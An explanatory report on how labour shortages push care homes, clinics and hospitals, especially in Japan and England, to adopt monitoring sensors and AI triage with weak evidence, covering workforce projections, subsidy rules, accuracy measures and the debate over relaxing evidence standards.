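# How labour shortages push under-validated AI into high-stakes care work

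## What is a care-worker shortage, and what counts as enough evidence?

Care homes, clinics and hospitals in many countries cannot fill their posts, and many have turned to sensors, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) to cover part of the work. Japanese nursing homes usually buy monitoring devices, which are sensors or cameras that alert staff when a resident leaves bed, falls or seems unwell. Japanese policy classes these devices, along with lifting machines and walking aids, as care robots, meaning devices that sense, decide and act to help residents or staff. Clinics and hospitals are more likely to buy AI triage, which is software that ranks people by urgency or directs them to a level of care.

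The concern is that much of this equipment is under-validated, meaning that it is used without adequate evidence, from the setting and task concerned, that it is accurate and improves outcomes. How much that matters depends on the task. A fault in rostering software might lose someone a day off, but high-stakes care work consists of tasks in which a missed fall, infection or emergency can kill. For example, an 88-year-old whose fall goes undetected at two in the morning may lie on the floor with a broken hip until the six o'clock round. Triage software may mistake a heart attack for indigestion, and the patient goes home. Rating an urgent case as less urgent than it is, as the software does here, is called under-triage. The dangerous error in high-stakes care work is usually a missing alert. Staff who rely on alerts have no particular reason to check on someone when none comes, so they may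 learn of the miss hours later or attribute the death to age.

### The size of the shortage

The standard projection for Japan comes from 厚生労働省's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), slides on care technology from the health ministry. Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022. The ministry expects the country to need 2.40 million in 2026 and 2.72 million in 2040, 570,000 more than in 2022. It calculates these figures by adding up local plans, as described in 厚生労働省's *介護分野における生産性向上の取組について* (2025). Municipalities estimate how much care their residents will use, and prefectures work out how many staff that will require.

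The 570,000 figure is the number of care workers needed in 2040 minus a past headcount, although people often quote it as a forecast of empty posts. The actual gap in 2040 will be smaller if the workforce grows and larger if it shrinks. The population figures on the same slides are not encouraging. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 is expected to fall from 75.1 million in 2020 to 62.1 million in 2040, while the number of people aged 85 and over is expected to rise from about 7.1 million in 2025 to about 10.1 million.

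Managers' reports give a more immediate measure of the shortage. *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) presents a survey of special nursing home operators for the Welfare and Medical Service Agency, a public lender to the sector. Frail people usually live in these homes for the rest of their lives. In late 2025, 64.0% of the 935 responding homes said they were short of direct-care staff. That was down from 69.0% a year earlier, but the average shortfall among homes that were short rose from 3.6 people to 5.5, and 9.5% of them lacked ten or more. Of the homes that were short, more than half had added overtime and 8.4% were considering cutting back or closing, the highest share since the survey began.

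Only 25.3% of the operators replied, and the agency had drawn its list from its borrowers and a standing panel, so the 64.0% is a rough guide to the whole sector. But labour-market data also suggest a shortage. In October 2025, care occupations had 4.07 openings per applicant, compared with 1.10 across all occupations.

The World Health Organization (WHO) projects a worldwide shortage of 11.1 million health workers by 2030, according to a statement of 18 September 2026 reported in Vojnović's *Do 2030. godine mogao bi se stvoriti nedostatak od 11,1 milijuna zdravstvenih* (2026). CNA's *WHO flags growing health workforce gap as workers and patients age* (2026) adds that a quarter of doctors are due to retire within a decade. The projection has risen from the 2022 estimate of 10 million given in WHO's *Key publications*. WHO defines "health worker" to mean mainly doctors, nurses and other health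 professionals. The people who wash, feed and lift nursing-home residents have separate occupational codes, so Japan's 570,000 should not be counted as part of the 11.1 million.

The estimated shortage is much larger under a different measure. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimates how many more doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists the world would need for every country to reach 80 out of 100 on an index of health coverage. Its figures add up to 34.4 million, about three times the WHO projection, even though they cover a narrower set of jobs.

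Africa has only 46% of the health workers it needs, yet an estimated 943,000 trained health workers there were unemployed in 2024, according to WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify*. The shortage is therefore at least partly a lack of money for posts. This matters to any argument that an AI tool is better than nothing, because there may be trained nurses available but no budget to hire them.

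### Why Japanese homes cannot simply pay more

A Japanese nursing home that is short of staff can raise wages, but it cannot raise its prices to cover the expense, as a restaurant could. Under the long-term care insurance that Japan introduced in 2000, local officials assess how much help a person needs, the insurance covers the care, and the government sets the price. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes prices as standardised across nursing homes. Homes compete on location, convenience and reputation instead. Custodial homes run at about 97% occupancy, which in most industries would lead businesses to charge more.

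The government does not fix wages in the same way, and homes must hire in the same market as shops and warehouses. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen, according to Eggleston and colleagues. Homes fell behind as other employers raised pay. In the survey by 溝川, 77.9% of short-staffed homes blamed wages below those in other industries, up from 65.7% a year before. Homes get relief when the government revises its fees. A revision that took effect in June 2026 raised them by 2.03%, nearly all of it for staff pay, and allows pay rises of up to 19,000 yen a month.

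A manager has few other options. The law sets a minimum number of staff per resident, so the home cannot run with fewer people. It can hire from abroad, pay for overtime, close beds or buy equipment, and public subsidies are available for equipment.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Staff can partly judge whether a tool works by counting its correct and incorrect results. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition staff are looking for whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. If 20 of 1,000 people have the condition, a tool with 80% sensitivity catches 16 of them and misses 4. If the tool also has 90% specificity, it correctly does not flag 882 of the other 980 people and raises 98 false alarms.

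| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of a tool's alerts that are correct, is 16 out of 114, or 14%. About six in seven alerts are false. If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff spend nine and a half hours checking them, including more than eight hours on people who do not have the condition.

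Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when the event is rare. A seller could truthfully call this tool 90% accurate, since it is right for 898 people in 1,000, but a tool that never raised an alert would be right for 980.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

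Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. On a ward where 200 people in 1,000 have it, the same tool catches 160 of them and raises 80 false alarms, so two in three alerts are now correct. A good result from a hospital where the condition is common is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a care home will get.

Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be to trigger an alert. Suppose a stricter setting gives 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Alerts fall from 114 to 61, which means less work for a tired night shift, but misses double from 4 to 8, which puts residents at greater risk.

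### The steps of evidence

Evidence about a tool tends to build up in a rough order, with the cheap and safe tests first.

Developers first measure a tool's accuracy on stored data, using old records or recordings whose outcomes they already know, preferably ones kept out of its training. This puts no one at risk and can show that the data contain a usable signal, but it cannot show that the tool works anywhere else. A model may have learned to predict infection from the fact that a certain blood test was ordered, when doctors ordered it because they already suspected an infection. A fall detector may have learned from healthy volunteers dropping onto mattresses. Small samples also make accuracy estimates imprecise. A tool that catches 16 of 20 cases could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

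External validation means testing a model on patients from places or periods other than those its developers used to build it. The test is meant to expose models that rely on one hospital's practices, which will usually do worse on it. But it still uses old data that are usually tidy, whereas on a working ward readings arrive late or not at all and sensors get unplugged.

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but staff do not see its output, so its errors can do no harm. The home learns how many alerts it would have had each night and how many would have been correct. Finding the cases the tool missed takes staff time, because someone must check what happened to the people for whom it gave no alert. A silent trial also cannot show whether staff would respond to the alerts promptly or soon mute the device.

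A before-and-after study compares a site's results before and after it adopts the tool, so the results reflect the staff as well as the tool. Its weakness is that other things change too, such as when a new manager arrives or the flu season ends. Homes may also buy sensors after an unusually bad run of falls, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whether or not the home buys anything.

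Whether a study provides enough evidence depends largely on what it measures. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) reports that monitoring sensors cut the combined time each night worker spent on direct care and rounds by an average of 17 minutes across 38 facilities. This is useful evidence about staff time, but it does not establish whether residents were safer. Because the total includes direct care, some of the time saved could be care that residents would have wanted.

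Japan's care insurance pays a productivity add-on to facilities that use monitoring and other devices and report results. To get the higher rate, a home must in effect run a small study. The health ministry (厚生労働省) explains that the home must keep up its improvements for at least three months after bringing in the devices, then compare the same residents and staff before and after. Residents' wellbeing and cognition scores must not have worsened, working hours and overtime must have fallen, and staff must have taken at least as much paid leave as before.

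This is a reasonable test of workload but a weak test of safety. Under the ministry's reporting rules, each survey needs to cover only about five residents, and the measures do not include falls, infections or hospital admissions. A home may leave out a resident whose decline it attributes to something else. The comparison also excludes residents who died between the two survey dates, because it needs a score from both.

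In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool by chance. With enough participants, the groups are otherwise alike, so researchers can credit a difference in outcomes to the tool. Researchers testing monitoring devices will often have to randomise whole homes, because one night worker can hardly use the sensors for some residents and ignore them for others.

Trials need many participants to detect changes in rare, serious outcomes. Suppose 2% of residents suffer a fatal or near-fatal event in a year and a device cuts that to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 10,800 residents in each group, and more if they randomise whole homes. Few care-technology trials have the budget for that, so they tend to measure more common outcomes, such as all falls, or minutes worked. Economists sometimes look instead for policy differences that arose for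 unrelated reasons. Eggleston and colleagues used differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidise, arguing that those plans had little to do with the staffing of any particular home. This design is stronger than simply comparing homes that bought robots with homes that didn't, but its validity depends on that argument.

Monitoring in use means that staff or the supplier keep counting alerts, misses, breakdowns and injuries after adoption. This is the only step that can detect slow changes, such as frailer residents or a software update that alters the alerts, and it may be the only one with enough cases to reveal a rare harm. But it has no comparison group, and it depends on people reporting what went wrong. A home with five or six empty posts may record very few misses because nobody had time to write them down.

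How much of this evidence is enough depends on what the tool replaces. If a home adds sensors but keeps its hourly rounds, a worker should find anyone the sensors miss within an hour of the failure, and a silent trial followed by careful monitoring may well be enough. If the home drops the rounds because it has the sensors, the same people wait until morning. Sensitivity of 80% is then acceptable only if the rounds did no better, and the home needs evidence about what happens to residents, ideally from a randomised trial.

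An AI tool can be judged against a trained worker, an overstretched worker or no care at all, and the choice of comparator can determine whether the evidence looks good enough. For a short-staffed home, the appropriate comparator is usually the overstretched worker, but few homes know how many falls and infections that worker misses. A silent trial can measure this if the people running it record what both the staff and the tool caught.

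## Why does a shortage lower the evidence asked for?

Governments and companies now routinely cite staff shortages as a reason to adopt AI in health care. Of the 50 countries that answered the survey behind WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025), 92% named reducing workforce pressure as a motive, while 8% had standards for who is liable when AI causes harm. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (2025), a study of critical care, opens by citing an outdated WHO projection of a world shortage of 18 million health workers. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, 2026) describes how OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health, a chatbot launched in January 2026 that draws on users' medical records, to people trying to navigate an understaffed US health system.

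A shortage is a good reason to want help, but it doesn't show that a particular tool helps, and researchers have done little to supply that evidence. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* (2025), a review of 22 studies, found that 20 examined how AI might support staff, while few weighed the risks and benefits for patients. There are at least five ways a shortage can lead buyers and regulators to ask for less evidence, and several may operate in the same building.

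### The comparator shifts from a trained worker to no care

When a clinic loses its triage nurse, it compares triage software with leaving patients waiting in a queue instead of with the nurse. Software that would have failed the comparison with the nurse can then pass without becoming more accurate.

In a hypothetical clinic, 100 urgent cases arrive among a much larger number of routine ones. A miss is an urgent case that waits as though it were routine.

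| How the clinic sorts patients | Urgent cases missed, per 100 | The tool compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted queue | 30 | 10 fewer misses |
| AI triage tool | 20 | |
| Trained nurse | 8 | 12 more misses |

The seller can truthfully claim that the tool prevents 10 misses compared with leaving patients in the queue, and the nurses' union can truthfully reply that it adds 12 compared with hiring a nurse. Which comparison is right depends on whether the money spent on the tool could have hired the nurse. If it could not, the clinic did well to buy the tool.

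Often the money would have bought part of a nurse. Suppose a nurse sorts a share *s* of the urgent cases and the rest wait in the queue:

Misses = 8*s* + 30(1 − *s*) = 30 − 22*s*

This drops below the tool's 20 misses once *s* passes 10/22, or about 45%. A nurse who covers half the cases therefore does slightly better (19 misses) than software that covers all of them. The formula also works if *s* is the chance of filling the post. A clinic with a one-in-three chance of finding a nurse should expect about 23 misses if it advertises the post, so it would do better to buy the software. If it can afford both the software and a nurse for half the cases, the expected number of misses falls to 14.

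The right comparison also depends on who is spending the money. A Japanese nursing home cannot use an equipment subsidy to pay wages, so its manager's alternative to the equipment is an overstretched worker. The government that created the subsidy could have spent the same money on wages, so it ought to compare the equipment with a worker those wages would pay for. A donor buying triage software for a country with unemployed nurses should likewise compare the software with hiring a nurse.

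In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use. When NICE backed four AI tools that help staff find fractures on X-rays, its director of health technology pointed to the high vacancy rate in radiology, according to NICE's *AI technologies recommended for use in detecting fractures*. The BBC's *AI to help doctors spot broken bones on X-rays* put the rate at 12.5% for radiologists and 15% for radiographers.

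NICE's guideline recommends that a trained reporter give a definitive report on the X-ray before the patient goes home, but in practice the report can come days or weeks later. The assessment behind NICE's decision, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), therefore used an urgent-care clinician reading the X-ray without AI as the comparator. The tools look useful on that comparison, and in one study emergency physicians' sensitivity rose from 61% to 74% when they used one of them. But NICE accepted that the benefit may be smaller where the definitive report arrives before discharge. Its experts also thought that the unaided readers in the studies had done worse than clinicians do in practice, which would make the tools look more helpful than they are. None of the studies took place in UK urgent care.

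NICE's choice is defensible because a specialist still reviews every X-ray later, and the two-year approval requires the companies to collect the missing evidence. But the comparison did not include the service NICE recommends, because hospitals often fail to provide it.

If shortages lower the evidence asked for in this way elsewhere, buyers who could have hired a worker with the same money will still compare the tool with unaided staff or no service in their purchasing documents. Buyers will also tend to keep the tool after the vacancies fill, without repeating the comparison.

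### Targets count installations, not outcomes

A minister who faces a shortage wants progress to report within a budget year. Officials can count installed devices by then, as Japan does with its targets for care technology, but they need longer to learn whether residents fall less often. Once funding depends on the number installed, a site gains little by testing a device first, since the test delays the installation and might lead the site to cancel it.

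NHS England launched its AI Diagnostic Fund in July 2023, with £21 million for AI that reads chest scans. At around the same time NICE, the body responsible for judging the evidence, found too little data to support chest X-ray AI for suspected lung cancer. It recommended using such AI only in research or with money from outside core NHS budgets, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals public consultation*. The fund may well count as non-core money, so NHS England did not necessarily go against the advice. But it was paying for deployment in 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts while NICE was asking for more research.

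The fund's conditions covered more than installation. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that NHS England released money only after hospitals had supplied baseline data, and required further data every six months after the tools went live. Seven of the ten regional networks in the study had trouble producing the data quickly.

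A more recent WHO/Europe report, covered in UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, argues that countries should judge their progress by how ready they are to govern AI rather than how fast they deploy it. That would remove some of the pressure to install it, but a country can have excellent oversight committees and still not know whether its patients are better off.

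A scheme's payment rules show whether it lowers the evidence asked for in this way. If a site receives the same money whether its residents do better, do worse or are never assessed, the scheme is paying for installations. Its progress reports will probably list devices and users but not falls or missed diagnoses.

### Products escape medical-device law as welfare or administrative tools

The maker of a medical device generally has to show a regulator some evidence of safety and performance. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A bed sensor sold to detect heart failure would normally count, but a company that sells much the same sensor to tell staff who has left bed may be able to call it welfare equipment.

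A shortage makes it easier for makers to sell sensors under the welfare label. A home with empty posts is more likely to ask how many night rounds a sensor would let it drop. The maker can answer that without making a medical claim, even though dropping rounds carries a medical risk. If a fully staffed home asked what the sensor does for residents' health, the maker would have to make a claim that a regulator could check.

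Evidence on buyers' own checks supports the same conclusion, though it does not concern the law itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* covers a survey in which 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data. Hospitals that used the models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to report local checks than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly think of administrative uses as low-risk. A scheduling model, for instance, may lead a clinic to double-book a patient who the model predicts will miss the appointment.

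US hospitals are quickly adopting predictive AI for administrative work. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67% (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

Inadequate checks also have causes other than shortages, and they affect technologies other than AI. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, points out that 70% of the NHS's digital health technologies have no documented safety assurance.

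Comparing the purpose that a maker states in its legal documents with what it tells care homes can show whether the label is the reason less evidence is required. If the maker describes a convenience in the documents but promises fewer night rounds in its sales brochure, it has avoided a test that the real use calls for. It would be even stronger evidence of the label's effect if makers presented better studies for the same function in countries that regulate it as a medical device.

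### Budgets and rosters assume that the tool works

Suppose a night worker leaves a nursing home, and the manager installs sensors and takes the post out of next year's budget. Six months later, someone proposes to check how many falls the sensors miss. If the result is bad, the manager would have to find money for a salary the home has already spent, and then find a worker. This gives the manager a reason to skip the check, or to settle for asking staff whether they like the sensors.

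Small savings are also easy to overstate in a budget. Monitoring sensors in Japanese facilities saved 17 minutes per night worker. At that rate, freeing one ten-hour shift would take about 35 workers, and few homes have nearly that many on at night.

The NHS chest programme shows that a tool can arrive months later than planned. According to Ramsay and colleagues, NHS England expected hospitals to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The first sites started in May 2024, and by June 2025 the tools were running in 43 of the 66 trusts. A hospital that had counted on help for the winter of 2023 would not have had it. The researchers studied procurement, not rosters, so the delay does not prove that anyone cut posts in advance.

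If a home cuts a post from the roster, or counts a saving in its budget, before anyone has results from that site, that is good evidence of this route. A home that was still undecided would write down what result would make it stop, and would keep the post in its budget until the results came in.

### The people who would evaluate the tool are scarce too

A home can end up with weaker evidence without anyone deciding to accept it, because it may want a proper test but have no one to run it. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, finding the tool's misses means checking the 886 for whom it gave no alert. At ten minutes each, that takes about 148 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work for one nurse. A home with five empty posts is unlikely to spare a nurse for that long.

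Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 41% of independent US hospitals with predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. A year earlier the figures were 44% and 66%, so the gap has widened. The survey did not measure vacancies, and independent hospitals may have less money or less helpful software suppliers.

Paige Nong, who led a study of the 2023 data, told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit local patients. If she is right, the hospitals that most need external validation are also the least able to do it.

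Pressure on staff drove the NHS chest programme but also slowed it, because the clinicians the tools were meant to relieve had to choose them, test them and train colleagues during a busy winter. Some members of the selection panels doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Two of the 12 networks felt they lacked the capacity to take part in the evaluation by Ramsay and colleagues and stayed out. One of them was having extensive trouble with the tools, so the published findings probably understate the programme's problems somewhat. Staff are still needed after adoption, as a clinical expert told NICE that monitoring a fracture tool in use relies on NHS staff to collect the data, even with the company's support.

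The best evidence for this route would come from following one site over time. If a ward's audits lapse in months when posts are empty and resume when it fills them, while its budget and software stay the same, a lack of evaluators is the likely cause. Comparing rich and poor hospitals would give weaker evidence, because they differ in many other ways.

### Is weaker evidence acceptable in an emergency?

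The case for early use is that delay does harm. If the invented clinic sees 100 urgent cases a month and the tool does cut misses from 30 to 20, a year spent waiting for better evidence means 120 more misses. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (2026) that the biggest mistake now would be to hold AI to a far higher standard than doctors set for themselves. In Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, he says that in many cases "the alternative is either bad or nothing." Rowe similarly complains that evaluators compare AI with an idealised clinician and not with the care patients actually get.

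Early use on a working ward can also give a supplier data that no stored dataset contains, such as how often cleaners unplug the sensors.

Some of the evidence for AI assistance is already good. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) randomised the order in which 101 US physicians worked on cases with and without AI. Generalists had sent these cases to specialists for advice, so they are a fair stand-in for care where specialists are scarce. The physicians did better when they had access to AI. Those who used it did better still, although they chose to use it and may have differed from the others in other ways. The study measured the quality of the physicians' decisions, not patient outcomes.

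Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla go further in a 2026 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, which Ranji discusses in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. They argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, even physicians who use AI. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) gives them some support. In all six clinical settings it examined, clinicians with AI judged more accurately than clinicians alone, but less accurately than the AI alone. If that held for triage, the nurse might no longer be the standard a tool has to beat. But it would have to be shown for the specific triage tool, and the invented tool misses more than twice as many urgent cases as the nurse.

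In the same New York Times essay, Wachter also wants close vetting of AI that acts without a clinician, and rules to ensure that tools for patients are accurate in high-stakes uses such as diagnosis. Triage software that sends people home before a clinician has seen them would seem to need both.

Ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman made the best-known argument against relaxing standards in a crisis in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism* (2020), written while researchers were rushing out small studies of COVID-19 drugs. They reject the idea that flawed evidence now is better than sound evidence later. Small early studies often show promise that later trials fail to confirm, and few treatments work so well that a small study without randomisation can detect the benefit. False leads then use up already scarce staff and money. They can also make patients and clinicians reluctant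 to join a randomised trial, because people come to prefer a treatment before anyone knows whether it works.

Some doctors object that randomising patients conflicts with their duty of care. London and Kimmelman answer that a trial is fair if experts are genuinely uncertain which option is better, a condition known as clinical equipoise, because then no participant receives care known to be worse than an available alternative. Whether a trial is fair therefore depends on which alternatives are available. A clinic that cannot hire a nurse may fairly compare its software with leaving patients in the queue, but the same trial would be unfair if the clinic could hire one, since it already knows that a nurse would be better than either option.

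London and Kimmelman also argue that research findings are a public good, so researchers should not be free to run whatever study is convenient. *Back to WHAT?* recounts that they cited more than 18 North American trials, with over 75,000 patients in total, that were all testing versions of hydroxychloroquine treatment. Simmons (2020), in *COVID-19 Treatments*, reports that London and Kimmelman preferred shared trials that test several treatments side by side. The same design would suit bed sensors, which many nursing homes now assess separately on a handful of residents. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* later gave some support to the worry about quality, finding that COVID-19 papers in three leading medical journals fell below those journals' usual standard.

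A weak study can leave the question open. Suppose the invented clinic misses 30 of 100 urgent cases before it buys the tool and 20 of 100 afterwards. With so few cases, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 22 fewer misses per 100 to 2 more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 30 to 20, the clinic would need about 290 urgent cases with the tool and 290 without. At 100 urgent cases a month, it could finish in about six months by using the tool on a randomly chosen half of the days. If the tool works as hoped, the trial would allow about 29 misses that immediate use would have prevented. That harm is real, but it is half of what six months without the tool would cause, and at the end the clinic would know whether to keep it. If the clinic used the tool on everyone from the start, it would have plenty of data but no comparison group.

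The argument from urgency is weaker for a labour shortage than it was for COVID-19. Researchers in 2020 feared that the outbreak would pass before a good trial could finish. Japan expects to need even more care workers in 2040, so a two-year trial begun now would finish with most of the problem still to come. Researchers can also save time without weakening the test. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* (2026) reviewed pandemic guidelines and found that they aimed to keep ethical standards the same while allowing more flexible procedures, such as online ethics committee meetings.

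The strength of evidence required should also depend on what the tool is allowed to do. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (2026) accepts that need far exceeds the supply of professionals, but argues that access to an unvalidated tool is not access to appropriate care. It would allow some low-risk aids to spread but require stronger evidence for AI that diagnoses, treats or handles crises by itself.

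Once the nurse's post has gone from the budget, dropping a disappointing tool is harder than defenders of early use often assume. The clinic has to find the salary again and recruit in the same market that left it short. Staff may also have lost the skill that the tool replaced. NICE warns that wider use of the fracture tools could lead to over-reliance and deskilling, and suggests that clinicians read each X-ray before they look at the AI's result. It also tells hospitals to consider, when negotiating contract length, that its recommendation may change after two years.

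## How does Japan subsidise care robots?

Japan's government subsidises care robots both when companies develop them and when care homes buy them. Support for development came first. A 1993 law promoted research into welfare equipment, according to a 2026 presentation by the economy ministry (経済産業省). In April 2013 the health and economy ministries named the care tasks, such as lifting people out of bed, for which they would subsidise new robots.

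A national Robot Strategy followed in 2015. According to Eggleston and colleagues, its goals included raising from 60% to 80% the share of people who want to use robots when providing care, and reducing care workers' risk of back pain by using robots to help with lifting. The second goal addressed a real harm to staff, but advertising could have met the first even if no robot worked well.

Purchase subsidies also began in 2015. The central government gave each prefecture a lump sum for improving long-term care, and the prefecture could spend part of it on robots. By 2017 the typical grant covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen. Prefectures usually decided in advance how many robots to subsidise, then accepted applications first come, first served. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had a scheme.

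For 2017, prefectures planned to subsidise between zero and about 1.2 robots per nursing home, with an average of 0.21. Estimates by Eggleston and colleagues imply that going from no subsidised robots to the average raised a home's chance of having a robot by about 9 percentage points.

Municipalities usually ignored a home's size, its residents' needs and its existing equipment when they shared out the grants. Where applications exceeded the budget, officials could have run a randomised trial at little extra cost by drawing lots and comparing how often residents fell in homes that did and did not receive grants. First come, first served instead favours homes with someone free to fill in the forms, and those homes may also be better run in other ways.

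### Today's rates and priority areas

The ministries' current list of priority areas took effect in April 2025. It has nine areas, divided into 16 types of device, and its title now refers to "care technology" instead of robots. Functional training, nutrition and dementia support are the newest additions. The health ministry (厚生労働省) set the ceilings below for fiscal 2026, which began in April.

| Priority area | What the products do | Grant ceiling per device (yen) |
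|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Help workers lift and move people | 1 million |
| Mobility | Help people walk, stand up or reach the toilet | 300,000 |
| Toileting | Predict when someone needs the toilet, help with clothing or handle waste | 300,000 |
| Monitoring and communication | Alert staff to a person's condition, or help people communicate | 300,000 |
| Bathing | Help with washing and getting in and out of the bath | 1 million |
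| Care-work support | Collect care records and put them to use | Up to 2.5 million for software, depending on staff numbers |
| Functional training | Help staff assess people and run exercises | 300,000 |
| Eating and nutrition | Help staff manage meals and diet | 300,000 |
| Dementia | Support daily life and individual care | 300,000 |

A home that meets certain conditions gets at least three-quarters of the price, up to the ceiling, and other homes get at least half. A separate 22 billion yen from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget covers four-fifths of the price. The ministry concentrates that money on monitoring devices, staff intercoms and record-keeping software because it considers their time savings confirmed. It does not cite a comparable finding about residents' safety as a reason.

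Care homes have unequal access to the subsidies. In its June 2025 plan for labour-saving investment, the health ministry acknowledged that budgets and support differed between prefectures, and that progress varied accordingly.

Every applicant must submit a plan for improving its work, report the effects for a set period and accept outside advice or training. To get the three-quarters rate, a residential home must also set up a committee on safety, care quality and staff workload, promise to put any financial gain into wages, and make its existing staffing more efficient. A home could perhaps meet the staffing condition by giving bed-making to assistants without cutting any posts. Even so, the higher rate encourages managers to plan around a saving they have not yet measured.

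### The grant for a 50-bed home

Chiba, a prefecture next to Tokyo, publishes worked examples of its grants. The figures here come from 千葉県's *令和7年度介護テクノロジー定着支援事業費補助金 昨年度からの主な変更点*, a summary of its rules for fiscal 2025. Chiba pays three-quarters of the price of a monitoring device, up to 300,000 yen each. It subsidises at most half as many devices as the home has places, so a 50-bed home can claim for 25, and it caps the total at 7.5 million yen:

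Grant per sensor = the smaller of 0.75 × price and 300,000 yen

Total grant = the smaller of (grant per sensor × number of sensors, up to 25) and 7.5 million yen

In one of Chiba's examples, a monitoring sensor costs 200,000 yen and the grant covers 150,000 yen of that. A home that buys 25 of these sensors spends 5 million yen and gets 3.75 million back. The 300,000 yen ceiling would matter only for sensors costing more than 400,000 yen.

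That leaves 25 beds, half of the total, without a sensor. To equip them, the home has to pay full price unless it applies for a package, which combines record-keeping software with devices that share data with the software. Chiba sets no limit on the number of devices in a package and raises the cap on the total grant to 10 million yen. The table uses prices from Chiba's examples, with software at 800,000 yen and a wireless network at 4 million yen.

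| What the 50-bed home buys | Cost (million yen) | Grant | Home pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sensors | 5.0 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 25 sensors and a network | 9.0 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 50 sensors | 10.0 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 50 sensors and linked software | 10.8 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| 50 sensors, linked software and a network | 14.8 | 10.0 | 4.8 |

Adding the software to 50 sensors raises the total cost by 800,000 yen but lowers the home's own bill by 3.55 million yen. It makes sense to favour linked systems, since staff no longer have to copy readings by hand. But the rules also reward a home for equipping every bed at once, when a cautious manager might have tried ten sensors first. A manager who starts with ten has no guarantee that next year's budget will cover the rest.

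The grants also cover more of the price than they used to. On the typical terms of 2017, a home would have paid 100,000 yen towards a 200,000 yen sensor. It now pays 50,000 yen at Chiba's three-quarters rate and would pay 40,000 yen at the four-fifths rate. A home that pays a fifth of the price has less reason to demand proof that the sensor works than one that pays half.

### What a device has to prove

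To qualify for a grant, a device mainly has to match a definition. *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査* (2025), a study by the consultancy Japan Research Institute (日本総合研究所), gives the definition for monitoring devices in care homes. The device must use sensors and a communications link to monitor several people at once, day and night. It must detect changes in their condition, notify staff throughout the building, store data and connect to other systems. It cannot rely only on residents calling for help.

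These are all functions. The definition sets no minimum sensitivity or limit on false alarms, so a sensor that catches 95% of falls and one that catches 60% could both meet it.

Since January 2025 the Association for Technical Aids (テクノエイド協会), a public-interest foundation, has kept a catalogue of products that fit the definitions. A maker or importer applies, outside experts review the product, and the association lists it under its priority area. Listing costs 11,000 yen a year for the company and 6,600 yen for each product, with renewals at half price. Prefectures use the catalogue to decide quickly whether a product qualifies, and they can judge unlisted products themselves.

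The experts can review a product again if doubts arise about its safety or effectiveness, according to the health ministry's slides from January 2026. In its description of the process, the ministry mentions no safety standard, trial or accuracy figure that a maker must supply before a product is listed, though the experts may well ask for more than the description mentions. A second review depends on someone noticing a problem, and staff may not realise that a sensor has missed a fall.

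The grant conditions do not set a minimum result either, though the home has to report the device's effects after buying it. Japan's productivity add-on has its own before-and-after test, which a home takes only if it wants the extra payments.

A place in the subsidy catalogue does not exempt a device from Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act. The Act covers equipment intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions, if it belongs to a category that the government has listed by cabinet order. Depending on the risk, the maker has to notify the authorities, obtain certification or win approval. A maker's claims for a bed sensor, for example, may bring it within the Act.

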